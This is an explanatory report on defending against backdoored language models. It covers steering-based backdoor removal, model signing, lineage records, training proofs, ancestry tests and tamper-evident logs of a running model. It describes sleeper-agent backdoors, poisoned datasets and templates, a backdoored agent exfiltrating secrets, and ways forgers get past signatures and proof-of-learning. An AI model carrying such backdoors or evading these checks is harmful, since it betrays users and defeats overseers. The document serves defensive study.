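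Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations whenever the model runs. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They took the vector's direction from an Anthropic method that detects when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Matsuoka puts the AUC of such detectors above 99%. But steering in that direction was no better at switching off the backdoor than steering in a random one. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate it.

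Researchers judge whether removal has worked by comparing the attack success rate before and after. They should also test partial triggers and related words, since removal might suppress only the exact phrase. The model must also remain useful, but Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to written answers. This is probably because a model can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

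A customer can check whether the model is still useful after treatment, but can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. The best substitute is to plant a few harmless backdoors in a copy of the model, apply the treatment and see whether they disappear. If they survive, the treatment is probably too weak, but even if they disappear, an unknown backdoor may remain, particularly if the attacker planted it differently.

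## What a model signature proves

A digital signature lets a customer check, almost with certainty, whether the files on its machine are the ones a particular party signed. This is enough to catch a checkpoint swapped on a hub, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when it was signed. Testing and inspection can't rule out a backdoor either.

### Digests, signatures and logs

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

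A customer who has the right digest can check a 30-gigabyte download by comparing 64 characters. But if the digest is on the same web page as the model, an attacker who replaces the model can replace the digest too.

A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check with the matching public key, solves this problem. The developer signs the digest:

signature = Sign(secret key, digest)

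Verify(public key, digest, signature) = valid or invalid

If an attacker changes the model, its digest changes and the old signature no longer fits.

The customer still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate, a statement signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, links the key to a name. Certificate authorities can make mistakes, and intruders can break into them, as happened to DigiNotar in 2011. Engineers then set up public logs of certificates so that website owners could spot any they had never requested.

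Such a transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. The operator combines the digests of the entries in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. For four entries with digests a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

where H computes the digest of its contents. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a, b), and the user recalculates the root. Even in a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 digests. If the operator altered an old entry, the root would no longer match the one that other people had already recorded.

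A log does not prevent anyone from signing something harmful. It makes the signing visible, so somebody has to be watching.

### Signing a model step by step

If the publisher signed each of a model's files separately, a user could combine signed files that don't belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. The Model Signing specification (OMS) from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) avoids this by putting one signature on the whole set. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) is a short guide to the format.

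The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest and signs it. The publisher uploads the manifest and signature as one small file next to the model, leaving the model's files unchanged. Before loading the model, the customer's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. Any mismatch fails the check.

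OMS works with ordinary long-lived keys, but a thief who copies such a key can sign models for as long as people trust the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses keys that last only minutes. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the public key to that login and is typically valid for ten minutes. The software signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public log, and receives proof of the entry, after which the publisher no longer needs the secret key.

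The customer can still verify the model years later, because the log entry remains after the certificate expires. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, it also protects against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name, since monitoring the log would reveal the unexpected entry.

Signing a model takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed it on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 gigabytes of files, took 1.5 seconds, and Llama-3.1-405B, with almost 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Computing digests took up nearly all of the time for the larger model. The signature itself added about half a second, and checking a signature took about six milliseconds.

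The customer also has to compute the digests. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that computing them while downloading a 140-gigabyte test file added less than 0.1% to the time. Computing them afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again.

### Three files and one altered neuron

Suppose a developer signs a model that consists of three files. The table shows the first eight characters of each digest, which are invented.

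| File | Signed manifest | Genuine copy | Copy with one altered neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab | e45b07d2 |
| tokenizer.json | 19fd3368 | 19fd3368 | 19fd3368 |
| chat_template.jinja | b0a2c5f4 | b0a2c5f4 | b0a2c5f4 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

If an intruder at the hub changes one neuron in the weights, the first digest no longer matches. If the intruder also writes the new digest into the manifest, the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder then signs the new manifest, the signature is valid but belongs to the wrong signer. Red Hat demonstrated the check on a signed copy of IBM's Granite model, and verification failed after the configuration file was deleted.

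Suppose an employee of the developer makes the same change an hour before signing. The software computes the digest e45b07d2, writes it into the manifest and signs the manifest. Every customer's copy matches that digest, so the check passes.

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible. If the developer signs once at the end of training and again at publication, anyone can compare the two manifests to see whether the model changed in between. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chipmaker signs the models in its catalogue just before publishing them. That signature would not reveal earlier tampering. Even a signature made the moment training ends does not protect against poisoned training data.

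### Attestations

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, a survey of software registries, distinguishes a signature, which ties a file to a key, from a provenance attestation, which is a signed statement about where the file came from. More generally, an attestation is a signed statement by an identified party, or by hardware, about an artifact or a running system. CoSAI divides attestations about models into three kinds of claim:

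- An integrity claim gives the model's digest. The signed manifest is an example.
- A provenance claim describes the process and materials from which someone made the model.
- A property claim gives some other fact about the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

A valid signature on any of these shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. The claim can still be false, or true but irrelevant. For example, PoisonGPT's makers could truthfully have signed a statement that their model scored within 0.1% of the original on ToxiGen.

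CoSAI leaves customers to decide whose claims to believe, and to stop trusting a signer whose claims turn out to be false. That should work reasonably well for benchmark scores, which anyone with the weights can measure again. It works less well for a claim that a model has no backdoor, because a false claim could go undiscovered for years.

### "The model is signed, therefore it is safe"

A "signed" badge on a model's page encourages people to reason like this:

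1. The signature comes from the party the customer meant to trust.
2. Nobody else can sign as that party.
3. The signer is honest.
4. The model was clean when the signer signed it.
5. The signature covers every file that affects the model's behaviour.
6. The customer's software checks the signature when it loads the model.

Therefore the model is safe.

Anyone can obtain a valid signature in their own name. The lookalike account EleuterAI could have signed PoisonGPT, and the check would have succeeded for a customer who copied the signer's name from the model's page. The customer needs to get the correct name from a source other than that page. A familiar signer's signature may also prove less than the customer thinks. NVIDIA illustrates its badge with Llama 3.1, a model that Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are as NVIDIA published them, but a customer needs evidence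 from Meta to know whether they are Meta's original weights.

A model signature can be trusted only if the signing key is uncompromised. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, each of which could let a stranger act as the account's owner. If a hub signs every upload automatically, a stolen token is enough to get a signature. Nesbitt notes that when a software registry signs uploads, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Short-lived keys reduce the danger but don't remove it. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

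A signature doesn't prove that the signer is honest, because a fine-tuner who plants a backdoor can sign the resulting model with a valid key. At a large developer, the risk comes from individual employees. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model, according to 2024 press reports that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

A signature is not evidence that a model is clean. An honest signer may not know that the model has a backdoor, for example because someone planted a few hundred poisoned documents on the web. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who argue for signing, acknowledge that a signature alone doesn't show what a model does or how it was produced. This is the weakest point of the argument for signing, because customers mostly want to establish that the model is clean.

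An OMS signature can cover a whole folder, but a publisher might sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that existing integrity checks rarely cover templates and configuration files, and a rewritten chat template is enough to create a backdoor. An attacker may also add a file after signing, so the checking software should reject files that the manifest doesn't list. A signature also doesn't cover harmful files that are never in the folder, such as the script that ProjectDiscovery's backdoored agent downloaded.

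Kliukovkin studied KServe, which many companies use to run models on groups of servers. When a model is in ordinary cloud storage or on a hub, KServe downloads it each time a server process starts, after the usual security checks on the software have finished, and runs whatever arrives. Kliukovkin has proposed verifying the model's signature at loading. The software would have to refuse to start if the signature was missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. It should also check the model's name and version, because an attacker could otherwise substitute an older release that has a known fault but a valid signature. Kliukovkin writes that the signature verifies "provenance, not intent".

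Even after this check, another program on the same machine could change the files before they are used. The Sleepy Pickle attack, which corrupts models already on the victim's computer, could do this. Sharif writes in a draft internet standard that signatures on stored files do not cover a model's outputs. Linking an output to a model requires records made while the model is running.

### What signing is good for

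Supporters of signing can accept all these objections, because they mostly make a more modest case for it. The main benefit is that customers no longer have to trust the distributor. CoSAI overstates this benefit when it writes that the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated", since the protection depends on the developer signing before the upload and on the customer checking the signature. Signatures could still have helped after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, when customers had to rely on the company's own finding that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. With signatures from the developers, customers could have checked their copies themselves.

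Signing also attaches a name to each model a publisher releases. Google (2023) argued that this would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. But the trail may end at an account opened under a false name. Accountability works better for companies that could lose customers and for employees whose employer monitors the log.

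Finally, signing makes a recall faster. When a developer learns that a release contains a backdoor, it can announce the digests of the affected files, and companies can search their machines for them. This finds exact copies, even renamed ones. An unsigned digest would also work, but a signature shows that the recall notice is genuine and identifies the release it concerns. Nesbitt (2026) similarly argues in *Signing is for the bad days* that signing software seems to add little until someone compromises a build server or swaps a file on a mirror.

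Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the objections that models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. Their timings answer the objection about overhead, but the one about urgency is harder to answer. The criminals who put malware on Hugging Face in 2026 mostly used their own accounts and often offered no model, so they did not need to alter anyone else's release. Signatures would have stopped them only where customers refused everything from unknown signers.

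### Why copies need new signatures

A signature covers exact files, so it does not carry over to a modified model. Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation all change the weights, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that each transformation requires "re-measurement and re-signing". An adapter is a partial exception because it leaves the base model's files and signature intact. It still needs its own signature, and neither signature covers how the two behave together.

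The new signature identifies whoever made the copy but does not show that the copy is faithful to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest quantiser can validly sign a backdoored file. To verify the copy by comparing digests, a customer would have to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file.

That is currently rarely practical. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the process. They then tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. The model pages gave enough information for one of the eight. Once they added two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight on a machine with a common type of processor.

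The two missing details were the number format used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The small rounding difference can lead the quantiser to choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. Turning the setting off made the results agree across the two types of machine in the main test, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model checked.

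Accepting files that are only close to the expected result would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without exceeding the differences between honest copies. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit.

An insurer with the necessary equipment can protect itself from a dishonest quantiser by downloading the developer's signed full-precision weights, verifying them, quantising them itself and signing the result. However, any backdoor in the original weights may survive quantisation. A designer can also make a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation, and repeating the process exactly would reproduce that behaviour.

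### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype at Google's hub, Kaggle, that signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and recorded each signature in Sigstore's log. The case study does not report how many models had signatures.

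Hugging Face lets users sign commits, the individual changes they make to a repository. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that only about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits they examined from 2023, or 0.06%, were signed. Of those signatures, 296 were valid. Hugging Face did not publish users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on its website to see which signatures were valid. A customer worried that Hugging Face had been compromised would have had to rely on it too. A signature also covers only one commit, and the commits before and after it may be unsigned.

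These figures date from when the researchers counted about 560,000 models on the hub, roughly a sixth of its present number. There is no known public count of signatures from this year.

Requiring signatures on Hugging Face would probably increase adoption more than further warnings would. In the same study, Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, had them on 97.1% of its files in 2023, compared with 1.0% on Docker Hub, which provided a signing tool but left its use optional. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no effect on adoption from well-known cyberattacks or new security standards.

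Customers also need software that checks signatures automatically. In July 2026, Kliukovkin reported that companies still had to set up this check by hand when deploying a model. Red Hat ships an add-on that verifies signatures as a server process starts, but an administrator has to tell it which processes to check. The proposal to build verification into KServe was still under review.

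## Recording how a model was made

A signature identifies who published a model, but it doesn't show which data the model was trained on or which base model it started as. A lineage record lists the data, code, base models and steps used to make the model. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company with good records can find every model made with it. The records are less useful against a supplier who lies, unless the customer has some way to check them.

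### What a lineage record contains

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the facts that a record of training should contain. The table below applies that list to an invented model that sorts the insurer's claims letters. The fine-tuner started from the base model Example-8B, trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the base weights.

| Part of the record | Entry | Digest (shortened) |
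|---|---|---|
| Base model | Example-8B, version 3.1 | 41d7c0be |
| Dataset | Claims letters, version 3, all 4,000 letters | 9ae2157f |
| Code | Training script | c8066b1d |
| Settings | Three passes through the data, 16 letters per update, learning rate 0.0001, random seed 42 | 2b94e3a0 |
| Environment | Container image with exact library versions, one Nvidia H100 | e17d58c6 |
| Steps | 750 training updates, then merging; start time, end time and log | 60fa9d24 |
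| Result | Manifest of the weights, tokenizer and chat template | b35c71e8 |

The digests matter more than the names. Someone could add letters to the files in "version 3" after training without renaming it, but the digest 9ae2157f matches only the files the fine-tuner listed. The digest of the resulting model prevents anyone from attaching the record to a different model. The random seed and library versions let someone else repeat the training.

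### Model cards, bills of materials and provenance statements

The most familiar record is the model card, a page where the publisher describes a model's purpose, performance and limitations. Model cards are mostly free text, so software can't easily check them or search them for a particular dataset.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components. The idea comes from ordinary software, where companies list a program's libraries so that they can find every copy of a faulty one. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a text-to-speech model. It names the base model as an ancestor, lists the training data as a separate component, and includes a model card with an error rate of 3.2%. But it contains no digests, although the format has a field for them, and it gives the dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT".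 A reader couldn't tell whether the data at the listed address had changed since training.

SPDX 3.0 records relationships between components, such as "trainedOn" between a model and a dataset. It can also record how someone built a program, including the settings, the start and end times and a digest of the configuration. But the conformance rules in its *AI* profile deal only with licences, and the *informationAboutTraining* field accepts any text, so a publisher can meet those rules while describing the training in one vague sentence.

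In-toto and SLSA, which also come from ordinary software, focus on the steps rather than the components. An in-toto statement gives the digests of some files and attaches a signed claim about them. SLSA provenance is one such claim, recording which system built the files, from what inputs and with what settings. At SLSA's higher levels, the build service writes and signs the statement itself, which makes it harder for the service's customers to forge. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reports that in-toto can also check that only the expected parties carried out the steps, in the expected order. The insurer could use this check to reject a model that a stranger had quantised between fine-tuning and download.

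### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose somebody discovers poisoned examples in version 3 of the claims letters. A few hundred could be enough to plant a backdoor. The insurer's records, again invented, show what it has made since:

| Artifact | Made from | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Claims model | Example-8B, claims letters version 3 | Fine-tuning |
| Small claims model | Claims model | Quantisation |
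| Contracts model | Example-8B, a contracts dataset | Fine-tuning |
| Combined model | Claims model, contracts model | Merging |
| Artificial letters | Combined model | Text generation |
| Branch model | Other-3B, artificial letters | Fine-tuning |
| Help-desk model | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The search starts with the claims model, the only thing made directly from the poisoned dataset. It then adds the two models made from the claims model, the small claims model and the combined model. The third round finds the artificial letters, which the combined model generated, and the last finds the branch model, which was trained on those letters. The branch model has a different base and never processed the original letters, so nobody would have suspected it without a record of what generated its training data.

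The contracts model is unaffected. Nobody can say whether the help-desk model is affected, so the insurer has to treat it as suspect or test it.

An affected model doesn't necessarily contain the backdoor, since later training may have weakened it or the model may never have learned it. But the poisoned examples probably reveal the trigger, and a tester who knows the trigger can check each model with only a few prompts. If the payload had first appeared in the combined model, the insurer could also have traced the records backwards to a short list of models and datasets to investigate.

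### A gate for incoming models

Tan and colleagues propose using these records to decide whether a model may enter a company's systems. Their "promotion gate" is software that examines each model before anyone trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. Besides the training record, the gate expects a release record that lists the model's digest, file format, scan results, any custom code and required permissions. It checks the format, verifies any signatures and in-toto statements, and scans the files. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reason for the decision.

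The insurer's gate might allow the claims model if the fine-tuner had signed both records, the digests matched, the weights were in safetensors format and the scan found nothing. Tan and colleagues would still have the insurer run it with limited permissions and restricted network access.

The paper's example is a checkpoint from a public hub that has no identified signer and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the checkpoint and quarantines it, with a note of what is missing and how to fix it, such as by converting the file to a safe format or supplying a signature. A company with a sandbox could then load the model there. If the model started unexpected programs or tried to contact an outside server, the gate would block it.

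The four-page paper, from March 2026, is a proposal with no results yet. It includes a plan to measure how many attacks the gate catches, how much it slows people down and how often it stops harmless models. The last measurement is essential because the planned score for catching attacks counts any rule that fires, so a gate that quarantined everything would score very well. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably reveal a subtle backdoor. A fine-tuner who planted one, used a safe format and signed a tidy set of false records would probably get through.

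### What makes a record believable

The quickest way to support a record is for the producer to sign it, which takes seconds or minutes. But a dishonest fine-tuner, or an employee who can edit the record, can leave out a poisoned dataset.

**Attested hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program running there. Atlas, a system from Intel, uses such environments for training. It computes digests of each step's inputs and outputs and signs them together with details of the software and hardware. Each new statement includes the digest of the previous step's statement, so a customer can follow the chain back to the original data. A public log stores the statements.

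Atlas added less than 8% to training time when Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the small text model BERT and one with models that rank search results. They also cite a study in which protected hardware added less than 10% overhead to fine-tuning language models such as Llama 2. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), however, describes full-scale training in protected hardware as often impractical, because the widely available kinds protect only the main processor, while large models train on graphics cards. Its method keeps the sensitive parts of training in the protected processor and rechecks a random sample of the graphics card's work. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents EVOLVE, a related system that proves individual operations in protected virtual machines.

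The customer has to trust the chip maker and the operator of the log. Atlas also assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware. That assumption is reasonable when the producer rents machines from a cloud company, but much less so when the producer is suspected of lying and owns the machines.

**Proof-of-learning.** Jia and Yaghini (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a check that needs no special hardware. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k updates and notes which data it used. A verifier takes one of these checkpoints, repeats the next k updates and gets weights W′. If W is the trainer's next saved checkpoint, the verifier accepts the step when

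d(W, W′) < δ

where d measures the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance can't be zero, because graphics cards introduce small random differences. Jia and Yaghini argued from experiments that forging such a log would take at least as much work as the training itself.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, disputed this within months and described forgeries that took less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one of these attacks to work and found that a verifier could stop another by choosing a smaller k. But they also built forgeries that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. One weakness was that verifiers saved time by repeating only the largest updates, which let a forger control which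 updates they checked. Another was the tolerance, since nobody understands training noise well enough to set a value that accepts every honest step and rejects every false one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version of proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) deals with the noise by saving the compiled program for each update, so that the update can be repeated exactly. The software signs a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates during training. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The finished certificate also lets a customer ask whether the training included a particular text, which would be useful after someone discovers a poisoned document.

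The chance of detecting undeclared data follows the same formula as the chance of hitting a rare trigger with random prompts. If undeclared data affected 250 of the 750 updates in the claims model, replaying 1% of updates would catch at least one affected update 92% of the time. If it affected only five, the chance would be 5%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of undeclared data, but their tests spread it evenly over the training. A trainer who could concentrate it in a few updates would be more likely to escape detection, unless the verifier demanded more replays.

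The larger concern is that the practical version does its checking on the trainer's own machine, inside a program scrambled to prevent tampering. Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't forge or alter this program. This is a bold assumption because a determined trainer can take as long as necessary to reverse-engineer the program.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** need neither trusted hardware nor a tamper-proof program. The trainer first publishes fingerprints that commit it to particular base weights and data. It then produces a short mathematical proof that each update followed correctly from them, which anyone can check without access to the data or the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one LoRA update takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the update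 itself. Proving the claims model's 750 updates would take 25 to 52 hours. Another system in their survey needs 17 to 31 seconds per update on two to four graphics cards, which would cut the total to between 3.5 and 6.5 hours.

A producer could practically do that for a small fine-tune, but not for training a base model from scratch. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes per update even for VGG-11, an old image classifier, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *zkLLMPoT*. *zkLLMPoT* instead describes an easier proof, of a finished model's test score. The trainer commits to the final checkpoint, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the checkpoint scores on them. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training lasted. But the proof establishes only the test score, and a backdoored model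 can also score well.

**Repeating the training.** The most direct check is to run the whole recipe again and compare digests. This costs as much as the original training and works only if the software gives identical results every time. It is realistic for many fine-tunes. For example, a customer with the data and settings for ProjectDiscovery's backdoored coding agent could have repeated its training cheaply in an afternoon, but few customers could repeat the training of the base model. Xia and colleagues mention a variant in which several companies run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement, so only one company has to be honest.

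| Evidence | Cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's signature | Seconds or minutes | The producer and its staff |
| Attested hardware | Under 8% more time on small fine-tunes | The chip maker, the log's operator and the physical security of the machines |
| Proof-of-learning | Storing checkpoints and repeating some updates | That forgery costs more than training, which is false for the published versions |
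| Replaying 1% of updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | That the trainer can't alter a scrambled program on its own machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times the cost of a LoRA update | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Repeating the training | A second full training run | Nobody, if the customer does it; otherwise one honest company among several |

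All the methods that check the training can confirm that the producer trained on the declared data, but not that the data was clean. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point, calling the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". If the claims letters contained poisoned examples from the start, protected hardware would still issue a genuine statement, and a zero-knowledge proof would still be valid. Repeating the training has the advantage that the customer must have the data and so can inspect it.

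### Testing a declared base model

A customer can check one entry in the record, the base model, without the producer's help. The test by Nikolić and colleagues counts how often two models choose the same next token, which can show whether a fine-tune is related to the base named on its page. The prompts have to be hard to continue, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. Suppose the claims model agrees with Example-8B on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of several unrelated control models on 41%. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the claims model is very probably related to Example-8B. The test reports a match only if the fine-tune agrees more often with the declared base than with every control, and it adjusts for the number of comparisons to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

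Two medical models can agree often because their developers trained them on similar texts, so comparing them with general-purpose controls would make them look related even if neither was derived from the other. Heavy further training can also hide a model's real parent.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on their own collection of models. It found 146 of 160 real pairs (91.25%) and falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, for a precision of 99.32%. But the test can't tell a parent from its child, because the agreement between two models is the same in both directions. A dishonest uploader could therefore present an altered copy as the original.

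Li and colleagues compare the weights of two models with those of a third from the same family to determine which of the two is the parent. Two fine-tunes of one parent usually change its weights in unrelated ways, so the changes that lead from the parent to each child are almost perpendicular. The changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child point in partly the same direction, because both include undoing the first child's training.

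The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, and λ the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's. The scores are then

from the parent: ρ

from the first child: (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

For unrelated changes of equal size, ρ is 0 and λ is 1, so the parent scores 0 and the child about 0.71. The model with the lower score is the likely parent. The rule fails when ρ is at least λ/2, for example if the first child changed only slightly from the parent and the other changed much more in a similar direction.

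On 176 language models from 16 families, the method identified the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. It was less reliable at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the models' pages on Hugging Face, so the figures measure agreement with what uploaders declared. If an uploader had lied about a model's origin, a correct result would have been counted as an error.

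Passing an ancestry test is no evidence that a model is safe. A backdoored fine-tune of Example-8B really is a child of Example-8B.

### How complete the records are

Most models on public hubs come with far less information than the claims model. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. More than half had no licence entry, and more than half had no record of how the uploader had made the model from its parent, for example by fine-tuning or merging, so a gate that required complete records would quarantine most of the hub.

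The researchers trained a classifier that uses each model's configuration file and tags to fill in the missing entries. This raised the number of chains in which they could trace how one model became another from 31,795 to 131,788. The added links are predictions and can be wrong. They also depend on files the uploader controls, so they help fill gaps left by careless uploaders but don't help catch dishonest ones.

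Most users don't trace a model's history beyond its immediate parent anyway. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey by Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 31.4% of 95 people who use models and 27.9% of 50 people who publish them said they did. The true shares may be lower, because only about one in 18 of the people invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most. Only a quarter of the users considered knowing the base model critical when choosing a model, compared with almost half of the publishers.

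Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training, including where the data came from, and to publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts most free and open-source models from the technical documentation, but not from the public summary. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training, which excludes nearly all fine-tunes.

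California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their datasets, including those used for substantial fine-tuning. It does not require a digest for each dataset, so customers could rarely tell from the summaries whether a model had learned from a particular poisoned version. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published voluntary guidance that recommends signed records of where data came from and how it changed.

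## Logging and checking a model in use

Signatures and lineage records describe a model before anyone uses it. If every check before then misses a backdoor, the insurer's next chance to notice it is when the payload appears. A log of the model's inputs and actions can preserve the trigger, which testers would otherwise have to guess, but it can't prevent the payload.

### What to record

Suppose a claimant's medical file appears on a stranger's server, and the insurer suspects its claims agent. The table lists what the insurer's investigators would want to find in the log.

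| Logged item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Digests of the weights, adapter, tokenizer and chat template | Was this the model the insurer had approved? |
| Software versions, temperature and other settings | How can someone run the model again in the same way? |
| Full input | What could have triggered the behaviour, and which data was exposed? |
| Full output | What did the model write, and who received it? |
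| Sampling seed | Did the model choose these words, or did someone tamper with the server? |
| Tool calls, with their results and any approvals | What did the agent try to do, and who allowed it? |
| Network requests, including name lookups | What left the company, and where did it go? |

Each entry also needs a time and a request number, so that investigators can match a network request to the tool call and input that caused it.

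The full input is the exact text the model received, after the chat template and agent harness assembled it. A log of the chat window would omit any instruction that a poisoned template inserted. If the model transcribes phone calls, the log has to include the recordings, because a voice trigger does not appear in a transcript.

The network entries should come from a gateway outside the agent's sandbox, because a command's own output can be wrong about whether data got out. The backdoored agent that Haryati and Zychlinski built ran a command that printed a message after sending each piece of a secret. In 5 of 25 runs the message never appeared, even though the request had already been sent. In another test a gateway blocked the leak, but the command still reported success.

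### Tamper-evident logs

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. To make edits detectable, the logging software includes the previous digest when it calculates each new one:

d_n = H(entry_n, d_(n−1))

As before, H computes a digest. If someone alters entry 500, its digest no longer matches the stored one, and correcting that digest means recalculating every later one. If the insurer sends the latest digest to an outside party every hour, a rewritten log will not match the outside copy, and only entries from the last hour could change unnoticed.

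The digests don't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. The log should therefore be out of reach of the server it monitors. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate server between the model and the outside world. This server records every input, output and seed, and blocks outgoing messages that don't match an input.

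Text logs take little storage. If the insurer processes 10,000 letters a day and each takes 10 kilobytes with its answer, a year's log takes about 37 gigabytes. Agent logs take more space because the harness usually sends the model the whole history at every step. A task with 100 steps and an average history of 100,000 tokens would add about 40 megabytes, or roughly one megabyte if each piece of text were stored only once. A large provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day would need about 180 terabytes to store six months of outputs.

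Privacy is a bigger problem. The log would hold every medical file and password the model had received, which would make it an attractive target. The insurer can encrypt it, restrict access and delete old text, but deletion seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. One solution is to store the text separately and put only its digest in the log. The insurer can then delete the text without breaking the sequence of digests. It should add a random number to each text before computing the digest, and delete that number with the text, so that nobody can identify a short deleted text by trying likely ones. However, nobody can rerun the model on deleted text.

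### Hardware attestation of a running model

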